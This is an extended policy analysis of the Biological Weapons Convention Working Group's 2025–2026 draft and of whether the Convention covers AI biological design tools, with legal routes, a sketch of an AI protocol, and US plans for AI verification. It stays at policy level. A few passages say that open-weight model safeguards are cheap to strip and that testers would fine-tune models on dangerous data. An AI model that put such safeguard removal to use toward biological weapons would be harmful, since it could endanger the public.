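The Convention has no standing group of scientists to advise its Review Conferences. The draft would create one, the Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism. Revisions since the October 2025 draft, the latest dated 27 August 2026, have changed many details, but delegates are still discussing the same basic structure.

Its larger part would be a Review Group to which every State Party could nominate one expert. Under the October draft, the group would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of the topics that governments have assigned. A smaller Reporting Committee would then use that review to produce findings and recommendations, and would meet twice a year for three days each time. Delegates agreed in February that the committee should have up to 25 members. The Review Conference would appoint them from candidates that governments nominate, but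 they would serve as individual experts and could not take instructions as national representatives do.

Both bodies would adopt their reports by consensus while recording minority views, and would normally meet in private. Neither could make policy. In August delegates settled part of the reporting schedule, agreeing that the Review Group would report to the States Parties every year and that the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years.

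The mechanism could also use temporary working groups for narrow questions. The October draft limits each group to 15 people and allows specialists from outside the two permanent bodies if they are citizens of States Parties. That would exclude a specialist with only Israeli citizenship, for instance, because Israel has not joined the Convention.

The obvious model for scientific review under the BWC is the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention from The Hague. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, examined the board among other possible models. The board has 25 members serving in a personal capacity and can set up temporary groups, including one on AI. The OPCW's Director-General appoints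 the members and can put questions to them. The BWC has no equivalent official, so governments would have to choose the experts and agree on the questions together.

In 2024, scientists met in Trieste to try out an advisory mechanism for the Convention, using AI as the test case. The mechanism's design was still under discussion in 2026, when UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held two further dialogues alongside the August session (UNIDIR, 2026).

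Under the October 2025 terms, the mechanism could take about eighteen months to report on a development in AI, which is longer than developers took to replace every model tested in Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial. Suppose the mechanism begins work after the 2027 Review Conference and a new biological design tool alarms scientists in mid-2028. The annual meeting of States Parties could assign the subject that December if it fell within a broad theme the Review Conference had already chosen. The Review Group would meet within the next 90 days, the Reporting Committee would then hold its two meetings, and governments would receive the results in December 2029.

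A temporary group might work faster. Delegates agreed in February that its meetings would need 60 days' notice, which its members could shorten. But the October draft lets governments create such a group only through a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless somebody objects. A government that disliked the question could block the group, or at least force a longer discussion.

Delegations also disagree about how to choose experts. Many want the text to require fair geographical representation and gender balance, while the United States has wanted to remove such references. In August it was the only delegation that did not join a consensus on resolving the disputed wording. Uganda's delegate argued that a country with frequent disease outbreaks should have a place in discussions about them. Spain and Panama were unwilling to weaken a reference to gender balance that the United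 Nations had used for decades, and Meyer agreed with them.

A gap in expertise seems to have attracted less attention. The October draft would draw the Reporting Committee from research institutions, universities, biological companies and defence organisations. It does not mention AI companies, although a university computer scientist could qualify and a temporary group could invite specialists from industry. Leaving out AI companies may help protect the committee from commercial influence, but people inside them often know the most about what unreleased models can do. The draft already provides for declarations of conflicts of interest. In August, some delegates asked what would happen to an expert who failed to make one and found no answer.

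### Where AI enters the text

The October 2025 draft does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Its closest phrase is "emerging and converging technologies", which diplomats use for areas such as AI and biology whose methods increasingly overlap. States Parties would be free to decide most of what to do about these technologies.

One recommendation encourages governments to stay alert to these technologies and share their national approaches. Another concerns national measures to prevent their use for deliberate misuse of biology, taking each country's circumstances into account. A third promotes voluntary horizon-scanning, or looking ahead for technologies that someone might misuse. The section on national implementation also encourages states to update their laws on dual-use technologies, a term that governments could interpret to include design tools.

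CBW Events' accounts of the February and August sessions record no proposal to name AI in the report, though Meyer raised the subject when he opened the August session. He mentioned recent reports of viruses designed with AI and warned of a gap between what the technology could do and governments' ability to understand and govern it. He said the purpose of the group's work was to close that gap.

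There is a reasonable case for leaving AI out of the draft. Article I bans biological weapons without listing them and has aged well, and a general phrase about technology can likewise cover systems that do not yet exist. But the draft's passages on emerging technologies contain mainly encouragement, not bans, so they give governments little to do. A state could adopt every one of them and still have no rule on who may publish a biological design model or what safeguards a chatbot needs.

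The report could provide a place to discuss AI, but it would not guarantee that discussion. The Review Conference could choose AI as a theme for the science mechanism, and the proposed group on verification would look at technologies that might help or hinder its work.

Even mild language on voluntary codes for scientists can be difficult for states to agree on. In 2021, researchers at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University worked with an international network of science academies to produce the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles that institutions can use to write their own codes of conduct. The October draft welcomed the guidelines as one useful model but would not make them binding.

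Even so, the United States proposed in August to delete the sentence that mentions the guidelines. Russia opposed the deletion, and Iran suggested that the group merely "take note" of them. China replied that an earlier version had used "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". The American objection is a little surprising because an American university helped to write the guidelines. The United States may object more to their association with China than to their content, but the published accounts of the session do not give a reason.

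### Paying for cooperation

Many developing countries care most about Article X of the Convention, and they have insisted that the cooperation mechanism advance alongside the scientific one. Delegates have even reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the two mechanisms match.

In the October 2025 draft, a Steering Group of 20 states would examine project proposals and recommend a package to the annual meeting of States Parties, which would sit for up to a day as an Advisory Group. A voluntary fund would pay for the projects, which could include laboratory training, disease surveillance, better national laws, and exchanges of equipment and scientific information. Projects would have to be consistent with the Convention's bans on weapons and on helping others acquire them.

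Recipients would also contribute. For example, if a small island state wanted $200,000 to train laboratory staff, the October draft would encourage it to pay 5%, or $10,000. Half of that could be in kind, such as rooms or equipment. Most larger or richer countries would pay 10%. The text only encourages these contributions, but the fund could not release money until it had received them, so in practice they look close to compulsory. Delegates adopted a paragraph on cost-sharing in February after India consulted the others.

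States have not agreed on who may contribute money. The Netherlands wants the European Union to be able to contribute and has indicated that it is unlikely to give money separately if the EU cannot. In August the United States opposed removing the brackets around wording that would allow funds from sources other than States Parties. Everyone else who spoke in the formal meeting supported a wider pool of donors. Guthrie found the American concern unclear and thought it might reflect a change of policy.

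India had a different complaint, about how the fund would be financed. All States Parties were originally going to pay for it through their regular dues, but contributions became voluntary during the search for consensus. India wanted any effort to attract donors to leave room for discussing where the money should come from.

States also disagree about what large donors should receive in return. Under the October draft, a state outside the Steering Group that provided at least 10% of the fund's target could observe the group's meetings and speak. Companies, foundations and universities would have to provide at least 20% for the same rights. An AI company that gave this much could therefore speak, but not vote, in discussions about biological cooperation. Some delegations think these terms give donors too much influence, while others fear that donors won't contribute without them. Russia objects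 more generally to observers speaking at BWC meetings. Canada and South Africa tried to settle the matter in August but failed.

### Sanctions and refused exports

The argument over export controls and Article X has returned in almost the same form as in 2001, and importing countries are still looking for a way to challenge export refusals. Negotiators now discuss it under the name "unilateral coercive measures", meaning economic and trade sanctions that a state imposes on its own authority.

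Both sides can quote previous Review Conferences. Several conferences noted that states should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes, and several also called for effective national export controls. The October draft restates both positions in the introduction to the cooperation mechanism, which lets negotiators proceed without deciding which prevails when they conflict.

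India and Norway led the talks, and India described the two camps at the closing meeting in August. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany were on one side, and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China were on the other. India offered a text that took most of its language from earlier Review Conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In India's view, both sides had made concessions, and the text brought them closer without resolving everything.

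Delegates agreed on one paragraph about restrictions and limitations on transfers after rewording it to recall what earlier conferences had decided. They left other parts unresolved. Cuba wanted the text to refer to "obstacles" to cooperation instead of the draft's "challenges". Delegates also disagreed over whether the Advisory Group "may", "should" or "will" publish a factual report on cooperation under Article X. The United States and Germany wanted "may", which would make the report optional, while Iran wanted stronger wording. France preferred to keep all three options open for the time being.

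The verb matters because a regular report could become a public list of refused exports. Such a list would be useful evidence for Iran, which is under heavy sanctions. The United States openly worried about the implications of stronger reporting language. The October draft could also cover AI models, because it would promote the exchange of "technology" and scientific information, and neither term obviously excludes software.

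### Another group to discuss verification

On verification, the draft would create another working group, open to all States Parties, to develop proposals for inspections and declarations, but would not create these measures itself. In February, Guthrie found a clear consensus that the 2027 Review Conference should set up this group, despite how the earlier negotiation ended.

The October draft would have the new group examine on-site and remote checks, compulsory declarations, and ways to investigate alleged breaches quickly. The group would also consider whether the Convention needs a permanent organisation. Governments could hold voluntary trials with companies and report the results. Under the draft, any method should produce timely and credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance while protecting national security, trade and intellectual property. The argument over the composite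 text showed how hard it is to do all of this at once.

**Legal force.** The phrase "including possible legally-binding measures" comes from the 2022 Review Conference, which chose it to avoid deciding in advance whether measures would be binding. Some delegations insist that effective verification has to be legally binding. Others accept a core of binding measures but also want to explore voluntary ones. In February a Dutch diplomat consulted delegations on alternatives and concluded that the chair's original wording was still the best basis. The issue was still unsettled in August, when the United States raised questions about the phrase, even though it has separately promoted an initiative to use AI for verification.

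In February the United States proposed that verification should cover only Article I and Article II, which requires states to destroy any biological weapons they hold. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include Article X, so that a rich country's failure to share technology would count as a compliance problem, as a weapons programme would. Others pointed out that the Convention contains prohibitions outside the first two articles. One is Article III's ban on helping others to acquire weapons, which would matter if a government supplied another with a specialised AI tool for a weapons programme.

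The disagreement affects what inspectors would have to examine. They could concentrate on agents, equipment and facilities if they had to check only Articles I and II, but verifying "all provisions of the Convention" could mean judging export licences and aid budgets, which would require different evidence and probably different people. India has also proposed that any arrangements apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner" to all States Parties. During the August session, delegates compromised on much of the remaining text by borrowing language from Article I, and they agreed on almost all the paragraphs about what the new group would discuss.

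### Who may decide between conferences

At the start of the August session, Meyer set aside two connected questions that threatened to hold up everything else: whether the new bodies must themselves work by consensus, and how much the annual meetings of States Parties should be able to decide.

The 2022 Review Conference scheduled these meetings for three days each December from 2023 to 2026, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Everyone agrees that the meetings should continue. Some delegations want them to oversee the new mechanisms and take administrative and substantive decisions, while others want to reserve those powers for the Review Conference, which is held every five years.

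AI can change a great deal in the five years between Review Conferences, which is one reason to strengthen the annual meetings. Another is that if only a Review Conference could appoint experts or choose topics, a single failed conference might leave the science mechanism idle until the next one. Annual meetings have also filled such a gap before. The 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a programme of work and passed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one.

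Those who want all decisions made by consensus argue that multilateral diplomacy depends on it. Opponents respond that consensus gives every state a veto, and some doubt that it suits scientific advice, because an accurate report may have to record disagreement. States also disagree about whether the mechanisms should need renewal. Under the October draft, the science mechanism's mandate would expire unless the next Review Conference renewed it, so one government could in principle end the mechanism by withholding agreement. Other delegations would prefer both mechanisms to continue until a Review Conference decides to close them.

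The closing meeting in August showed how sensitive this is. Pakistan presented revised text on the science mechanism, hoping to include it in the next draft. Russia asked to put an entire paragraph in brackets because it was connected to the consensus principle. Germany then asked for brackets around the words "by consensus". Russia replied that it would rather return to the chair's earlier version, and Pakistan withdrew the change.

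Before the August session, CBW Events described Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had recently raised objections, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. Ministers from the two countries had met a week earlier and promised closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC. But the delay is difficult to attribute to Iran and Russia alone, because during the session the United States was isolated on outside donors and the choice of experts, and also objected to the Tianjin guidelines. On confidence-building measures, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to study the same compromise, then accepted an updated version that afternoon.

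### The timetable

At the beginning of October 2026 the final session was still two months away, so there was no outcome to report. Delegates planned informal consultations before then. The formal calendar leaves them very little room:

| Date | Meeting | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7–11 December 2026 | Tenth and final session of the Working Group | Agree on the report by consensus |
| 14–16 December 2026 | Annual meeting of States Parties | Set the dates of the next Review Conference |
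| 2027 | Tenth Review Conference | Decide whether to adopt the recommendations and create the new bodies |
| Expected in 2032 | Eleventh Review Conference | Receive the verification group's report |

The group has five of its 60 days left. Guthrie notes that final compromises often appear only when a deadline is close, but that negotiations have also failed because too much was left to the last few days. Personnel changes make it harder to finish in time. Guthrie thought that by February 2026 only a handful of the people in the room had taken part in the briefings on scientific advice held before the 2022 conference.

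Bencini told the August session that the process risked "imploding" without an agreement. Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of similar talks if these failed. Some individual delegates have already wondered about moving part of the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Protocol's ban on use could support discussions about investigations and scientific advice. It has no counterpart to Article X, so states would not have to balance two mechanisms against each other. However, the Protocol would help less with weapons that a state was developing but had not used.

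Even if the negotiations succeed in December, the Review Conference will still have to make the important decisions, under the same consensus rule. It would have to establish the mechanisms, fund them and enlarge the four-person Implementation Support Unit. The October draft proposed a staff of seven, but delegates left the number blank in February. The order of steps is also a problem, because one plan has the chair of the science mechanism compile a list of candidates before the conference, when the mechanism would not yet exist. Meyer has asked delegations to look for decisions that the conference could put into effect immediately, so that the new bodies do not spend another cycle preparing.

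The verification group would take longest. The October draft provisionally allots it 20 meeting days a year and has it report to the Eleventh Review Conference, unless states call a special conference sooner. CBW Events (2025) describes this as the first phase of a longer plan, in which substantive negotiations would, with luck, follow the Review Conference. If those negotiations began in 2033 and took as long as the talks of 1995 to 2001, they would finish around 2039, and governments would still have to ratify the result.

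## What a protocol on AI would have to contain and how it could be adopted

The Working Group's timetable does not provide for rules on AI, so a government that wanted them would have to propose them separately. How much it would need to propose depends on what the Convention already covers.

### What the existing text covers

Synthetic DNA, which laboratories now order from an industry that did not exist in 1972, raised a similar question earlier. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Convention governs it. The general rules for interpreting treaties give words their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Article I bans agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers an organism assembled from purchased DNA as well as one taken from a sick animal.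 The paper adds that general terms in a treaty can cover later inventions, and that international law applies to new technology unless a treaty excludes it.

This reasoning confirms that the ban covers agents a state makes with AI. The ban does not cover the AI model itself, because it applies to agents, however they are made, and does not restrict the methods used to make them.

Article I also bans equipment, but only equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". A sprayer built to spread a toxin fits that description, and the software that steers it might count as part of the sprayer. A biological design tool does not fit, because it helps to invent agents rather than use them. Even a tool that a military laboratory trained only for weapons research would fall outside the description, although the research itself would breach the ban on development.

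Training data and model weights are harder to bring under the Convention's ban. Past Review Conferences agreed that the ban extends to the "components" of agents, and Alexanian and colleagues argue that this includes DNA, which is a physical part of an organism. A file containing a genetic sequence only describes DNA, but a lawyer could argue that it counts as a component because a machine can make the DNA from it. That argument is much weaker for a model's weights, which are values calculated from a huge number of such files and do not correspond to any one organism.

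Article III also does not stop a company from giving private individuals online access to a model. Its ban on assistance could easily include such access, but it covers only help to states and international organisations. Its ban on transfers extends to private individuals, but only for items that Article I bans, and an online service is not one of them.

Article IV is more promising because it requires states to "prohibit and prevent" banned activities by anyone on their territory. Alexanian and colleagues conclude that states must therefore control synthetic DNA. They can cite existing practice as support, since every country they know to host a DNA synthesis company restricts exports of genetic material, though few have similar rules for domestic sales.

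Supporters of AI rules can cite less established practice. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer may publish an advanced model. Article IV also lets each government judge which measures are necessary, so a government that reads the laboratory trial with novices as showing no effect can claim in good faith that it need not act yet.

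### A tool from one country, misused in another

Suppose a company in state A trains a biological design tool to help develop medicines and publishes its weights. A man in state B, acting alone, downloads the tool, uses it to design a more harmful toxin and tries to make it. Both states are parties to the Convention.

Article IV obliges State B to outlaw what the man is doing and to try to stop him. If it has no such law, it is in breach of Article IV even if he fails. It does not breach Article I, because he is not working for the government.

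State A is in a much stronger position. The company neither made nor held a toxin, so nobody in state A did what Article I prohibits. State A did not transfer a banned item or help another government. Article IV does apply to the company, but it requires state A to prevent work on banned agents only within its own territory, jurisdiction or control, and that work is happening in state B. State A could say that it already punishes anyone who knowingly helps to make biological weapons, and that the company knew nothing about this man.

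The Convention therefore leaves a gap in state A's duties before the release. Only state A could have required the company to test the tool or restrict access to it, but the Convention does not clearly oblige state A to do so. State B has the stronger duty but no influence over the company's decision to publish.

Changing the facts changes the answer in some ways:

- If the company keeps the weights and sells access online, it can notice suspicious requests and close the man's account. Its records could also help the police in state B. But the Convention gives state B no right to those records, only the right to consult state A under Article V.
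- If the man works for state B's army, state B breaches Article I. State A would breach Article III if it helped the army itself, and arguably if it knowingly let the company do so. Publishing a tool for everyone in the world is harder to describe as assistance to one government.
- If state A licenses exports of sensitive biological technology, the company may need permission to sell the tool to one foreign customer. Export laws commonly exempt information that is already public, however, so it might need no permission to give the tool to everyone.

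James Giordano, who directs a technology centre at the US National Defense University, makes a similar criticism of the Convention. In *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), he writes that governments can use the Convention's language to condemn a malicious product, but that the text does not address the earlier activities that made the product possible. He notes that people can now send much of what matters abroad as data, laboratory scripts or online services.

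### Five ways to change the rules

Governments could close the gap through at least five legal routes, which differ in who can block them and how many states they would bind.

| Route | Who must agree | Whom it binds | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment under Article XI | A majority of States Parties, or 95 of 189 | Only states that accept it | None adopted since 1975 |
| Separate protocol | The negotiating states, by consensus if they work under the Convention | Only states that join it | Ten years of work, from 1991 to 2001, without a result |
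| Interpretation recorded by a Review Conference | All States Parties present, by consensus | All States Parties, but politically, not as new law | Confidence-building measures, agreed in September 1986 and worked out in detail by April 1987 |
| Security Council resolution | Nine of the Council's 15 members, with no veto | All 193 members of the United Nations | Resolution 1540, about seven months from President Bush's call for it to its adoption in April 2004 |
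| New work under the Geneva Protocol of 1925 | The parties to that treaty | Those parties, and only on use in war | Signed in June 1925, in force in February 1928 |

An amendment would be harder to adopt than it looks. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 190 States Parties after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, so 96 would have to accept an amendment before it bound anyone. Acceptance usually requires approval at home, often by a parliament. If only 96 accepted, the other 94 would keep the old treaty, and the countries with the leading AI companies might be among them.

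Iran proposed an amendment in 1996 to add the word "use" to Article I, which bans having biological weapons but does not mention using them. The States Parties did not adopt it, but they recorded an understanding that use is "effectively a violation" of the article, and the same words came before the Seventh BWC Review Conference in 2011. This achieved most of what Iran wanted without changing the treaty.

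An interpretation on AI could be just as short. The Review Conference could record that Article IV requires each state to take measures against the misuse of AI for banned purposes. This would build on agreed language, because the 2011 conference affirmed that Article I applies to all relevant developments in the life sciences "and in other fields of science". In the worked case, the interpretation would make it harder for state A to claim that it had no duty at all.

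But a sentence in a declaration cannot set up tests, registers or deadlines, and few parliaments would accept that it obliges them to license companies. Consensus has also become harder to reach. At the last Review Conference, a committee held 11 meetings to review the Convention article by article and failed to agree, according to the *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). States last agreed on such a review in 2016.

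The confidence-building measures are a more encouraging precedent. According to a background paper for the Ninth BWC Review Conference, experts from only 39 States Parties settled the details in just over two weeks. However, those measures involved governments reporting on themselves and did not regulate anyone.

The Security Council could act fastest and bind the most states. Resolution 1540 requires every member of the United Nations to outlaw attempts by "non-State actors" to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control "related materials". These include technology that could be used to design such weapons, if a relevant treaty, arrangement or national control list covers it. A government that put certain biological design tools on its control list could therefore treat them as covered under the existing resolution. A new resolution could require every government to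 list them, which would give state A the duty that the Convention leaves unclear.

This route has political and practical drawbacks. Some governments complained in 2004 that fifteen states were making law for everyone else, and any of the five permanent members could veto a rule that inconvenienced its companies. Implementation has been slow even where the law is clear. A 2022 review cited by Alexanian and colleagues found that 40% of United Nations members had export control lists for biological materials, eighteen years after the resolution. The resolution also concerns private actors, so it would add little against a state programme.

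The Geneva Protocol would help least with this problem. Its ban covers only use in war, so it would not apply to the man in state B or to the company. Its parties also hold no regular meetings and would first have to agree to meet.

An amendment or a separate protocol could contain detailed duties and still bind only the members that consent to it. A protocol would be more practical, because its negotiators could let it take effect with fewer than 95 members; the 2001 text required 65. The Working Group's mandate allows it to recommend a protocol, but the group has no time left to draft one. At most, the 2027 Review Conference could tell a new group to start negotiating.

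### Deciding which systems to cover

The first article of a protocol would have to define the AI systems it covers. A definition such as "any AI system that could help to develop a biological weapon" would remain usable as AI changes, but it would include ordinary chatbots and standard research software, and each government would apply it differently.

A limit on computing power is easier to check. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold was lower for biological models because they can be dangerous with a thousandth of the computing. But developers keep learning to do more with less computing, so a fixed limit can miss dangerous models while still covering harmless ones. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months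 after it was issued, before this problem could matter much.

Negotiators could instead set a limit based on what a system can do. For example, the protocol could cover any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success at laboratory work. Active Site's trial shows how difficult such a limit would be to apply. Its results were consistent both with the models reducing the chance of success and with them more than doubling it, so a regulator could not have determined whether they exceeded the limit. By the time a larger trial produced a clear result, developers would probably have replaced the models.

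Expert judgement is quicker but also goes out of date. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* describes an assessment by the US National Academies, which judged that the tools of the time could not modify or create pathogens and knew of no suitable training data. Later phage genomes designed with AI do not contradict this for viruses that infect people, but they would have made obsolete any rule that assumed AI could not design a working viral genome.

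The boundary between biological models and other AI systems is also shifting. A spring 2026 survey by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) found that biological tools had improved steadily in the few months since its previous survey, and that AI systems that write and run code had made computational biology easier. Such a system may have little biological knowledge but can operate a design tool for someone who does not understand the tool, so a protocol that covered only biological models would miss it.

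Giordano recommends putting the changeable parts in a "living" annex, which states would review on a schedule. It would contain shared definitions, categories of risk, and signs of suspicious activity that cover processes and scale as well as lists of organisms. The idea is sensible, but someone has to approve each update, and that can be slow. After the poisonings in Britain, governments proposed adding new nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's control list in October 2018. The change had strong support but took effect only in June 2020, twenty months later.

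Maritime treaties use a faster method, under which a technical update binds every member that does not object by a deadline. This could work for AI, though a state with a large AI industry might object to most updates that affected it.

### What states would require of developers

The core duty would fall on governments, since a treaty of this kind does not bind companies directly. Each member would pass a law requiring developers under its jurisdiction to test a covered system and notify a national authority before releasing it, to check who uses the most dangerous functions, and to protect the weights from theft.

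Governments would often have trouble working out which of them was responsible for a model. Researchers at universities in three countries may train a model on rented computers in a fourth and publish it on a website based in a fifth. The protocol could give responsibility to the country where the releasing organisation is registered, but a company could then move to a country that had not joined. Assigning responsibility would have been easier under the protocol text abandoned in 2001, because it covered facilities that are hard to move, such as vaccine plants with large high-containment areas.

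Before release, developers would have to show how much the system could help someone with banned work. For a language model, they could use written questions and trials with volunteers. A design tool is harder to test because the only way to check a design is to make it. Making a dangerous agent to test the tool would need a protective justification under Article I, and other states might not believe it. Testing with harmless stand-ins such as phages is less dangerous, but good results would not prove that the tool works equally well on human pathogens.

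Open weights would be the hardest part of the negotiation, because developers cannot withdraw a published model. Özcan and colleagues add that removing a model's safeguards is often cheap, and that users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers reportedly used its models.

Özcan and colleagues propose basing how openly a model is released on the results of a risk assessment. For example, a protocol could allow free publication of low-risk models, limit riskier ones to approved researchers, and make the most dangerous available only online. Since nobody can correct a mistake after publication, testers would have to do what a hostile user would do, removing the model's safeguards and training it further on dangerous data.

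This would work only if it covered most developers able to make such models. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If the gap is still similar, keeping a model closed in member countries might delay wider access by less than two years, unless developers elsewhere also held back. The delay could be shorter for biological design tools, because many of them are small, and academic groups already publish them.

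A protocol could also ban hosting or keeping a model that its members consider too dangerous. That might remove the easiest download links, but it would do little about private copies. Police would also have to distinguish criminals from the many biologists who downloaded the model when it was legal.

### Sharing warnings without sharing recipes

A system of incident notices would be easier to agree on. A developer might have 72 hours to tell its government about the theft of model weights, a serious attempt to use its system to make a weapon, or a safeguard failure that had made dangerous help available. The government would then warn any other country affected. In the worked case, an online provider's warning about the man could reach the police in state B before he had made anything.

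The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a good precedent for a narrow treaty of this kind. Governments adopted it in September 1986, after the Chernobyl accident that April, and it entered into force in October. But the accident was obvious to everybody, and radiation crossed borders whether or not a government reported it. A suspicious conversation with a chatbot leaves no such trace. Companies might hide incidents to avoid lawsuits, or send so many doubtful reports that officials could not find the serious ones. The Biological Weapons Convention's secretariat, with four people, is too small to sort them.

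Publishing test results in full can be dangerous. A report that proves a model can help with a weapon may have to describe what the tester asked and what worked, which would help anyone trying to do the same. The protocol could have governments publish only the conclusion and the level of access required, and have a small group of security-cleared experts review disputed cases.

States would then argue over who belonged to the group. The proposed science committee would have up to 25 experts nominated by governments, some of which suspect one another of running weapons programmes. Excluding nominees from suspected states would protect the information, but it would conflict with the demand for fair geographical representation. The excluded governments would also have to trust their rivals' conclusions. A government that kept all the details to itself could exaggerate a danger to keep out a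 competitor's model.

### What poorer states would get in return

Many governments would have few AI companies to regulate but would still have to write laws, train officials and assess imported tools. They could save money by accepting another country's tests, though they would then depend on the few governments that can run them. They would also worry about losing access to open models, which are often the only advanced models their researchers can afford.

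Article X gives them an argument for compensation but not a clear entitlement. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint on cooperation under the Convention, points out that without a protocol, each State Party decides for itself what the article requires. An earlier draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group contained a bracketed demand for universal, non-discriminatory agreements on transfers of sensitive technology. A similar demand would probably come up in talks on AI.

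UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* contains advice from three specialists on the Working Group's draft. One of them, Cassidy Nelson, suggests counting cloud computing and credits for secure access to AI models as "equipment" under the proposed cooperation mechanism. A laboratory in a poorer country could then use an advanced model without buying expensive hardware, and the developer would not have to publish the model's weights.

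This would meet a real need, and it is probably the best available answer to the conflict between access and control. But the foreign company or government supplying the service could cancel it overnight. Iran and Cuba already object to sanctions on laboratory goods, so they have little reason to prefer such a service to a model they can keep.

### What people have actually proposed

No state is known to have formally proposed a protocol on AI under the Convention. None of the 50 most recent titles in CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*, a document catalogue running to late August 2026, mentions AI. The only working paper it lists for the group's ninth session is Iran's, on attacks against biological facilities. However, the catalogue is incomplete, and a paper on science in general may discuss AI. The United States has promoted an AI initiative at the United Nations,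 but its purpose is to help check compliance with the existing rules.

Governments receive advice on the subject. UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit organised an online briefing on advanced AI on 5 February 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026). The proposals, however, have come from individual researchers, and most concern interpretations or guidance.

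Two entries in a 2025 competition for young biosecurity specialists, which NTI sponsored with several other organisations, disagree about whether the Convention needs a new definition. The views are the entrants' own. Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025), in *Redefining Biological Weapons*, want a Review Conference or special meeting to affirm a wider definition of a weapon, which would include "digital systems, computer code, or other means of delivery" designed to enable the production or use of biological agents for hostile purposes.

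They have in mind attacks such as hacking a DNA synthesiser so that it produces a toxin instead of a harmless protein. Their wording would cover malicious code written for that purpose. It would not cover the company in state A, even if a user of its tool had hostile intentions, because the company designed the tool for medicine.

The definition also includes code that disrupts the supply of a critical biological product. Borkar and colleagues cite the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which halted vaccine production at Merck. Under their wording, a similar attack with a hostile purpose could count as a biological weapon even though it involved no organism or toxin. That would be a large change to present as a clarification, and states that opposed it could reasonably insist on a formal amendment.

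Bijl, Cürük and Ding's *The INTENT Framework* argues that the Convention's current definition already covers pathogens designed with AI, and that the real weakness is that intent is hard to prove. The paper recounts that after Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands held that the Convention did not cover insects. Since governments could not agree that an insect can be a biological weapon, they are unlikely to agree quickly on whether computer code can be one.

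Bijl and colleagues would instead grade laboratories and production sites from 1 to 4 on technical risk, management oversight, negligence and transparency, with 4 the most worrying. States might accept this more readily because a poor grade would not amount to an accusation of making weapons. But the scores can be averaged, and a laboratory that refused all scrutiny but scored 1 on the other three criteria would average 1.75, close to the grade for probably peaceful work with inconsistent safety. The framework would also need major changes before it could be applied to AI companies, since many of its indicators concern pathogens, samples and containment. Bijl and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot or using the framework in national oversight, neither of which needs a protocol.

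Geoffrey Otim's recommendation to the UNIDIR panel comes closest to describing what an AI protocol would contain. He proposes an "AIBiodesign Safety Framework" to harmonise safety filters, levels of access, definitions of forbidden areas, developers' responsibilities and expectations for audits, with help for countries in the Global South. The recommendation is one paragraph long, and he does not specify whether any of this would be legally binding or who would carry out the audits.

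The panel's other recommendations are voluntary. Sana Zakaria wants the new science mechanism to share its findings on AI design tools quickly, so that states that ask for help can find weaknesses in their own rules. Nelson wants the Working Group's language on codes of conduct to cover people who work in AI and computational biology. A code would not bind developers, and it might meet the same resistance as the Tianjin guidelines.

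Nelson's most immediately usable proposal is for the Review Conference to make AI and the life sciences the first broad theme of the science mechanism. States could do this without a new treaty or a definition of AI, though they would still need consensus to create the mechanism and choose the theme.

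## Whether AI could help verify compliance with the Convention

The United States has proposed using AI to check whether governments are complying with the Convention. People often discuss this proposal together with the idea of a protocol on AI, which would set rules for what developers may release and to whom, but the two ideas concern different actors and need different evidence.

A company that monitors its chatbot for signs of a plot can see what its private users type. RAND (2026) includes this kind of monitoring among nine safeguards against AI-enabled attacks, and also recommends that companies and governments share warning signs that look harmless on their own. A system for checking compliance, by contrast, would have to monitor ministries, military laboratories and state-owned factories, which control most of what outsiders can see. A state could license every AI model on its territory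 and still run a secret weapons programme, and a system that exposed the programme would not stop an individual acting alone from misusing a published design tool.

### What the United States has proposed

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed the recent pandemic on reckless experiments abroad and said he hoped the United Nations could play a constructive role.

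The announcement surprised people who follow the Convention, because the United States had rejected the verification protocol in 2001 and had been wary of verification ever since. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, argued that States Parties should spend less time analysing the proposal's details and more time using the political opportunity.

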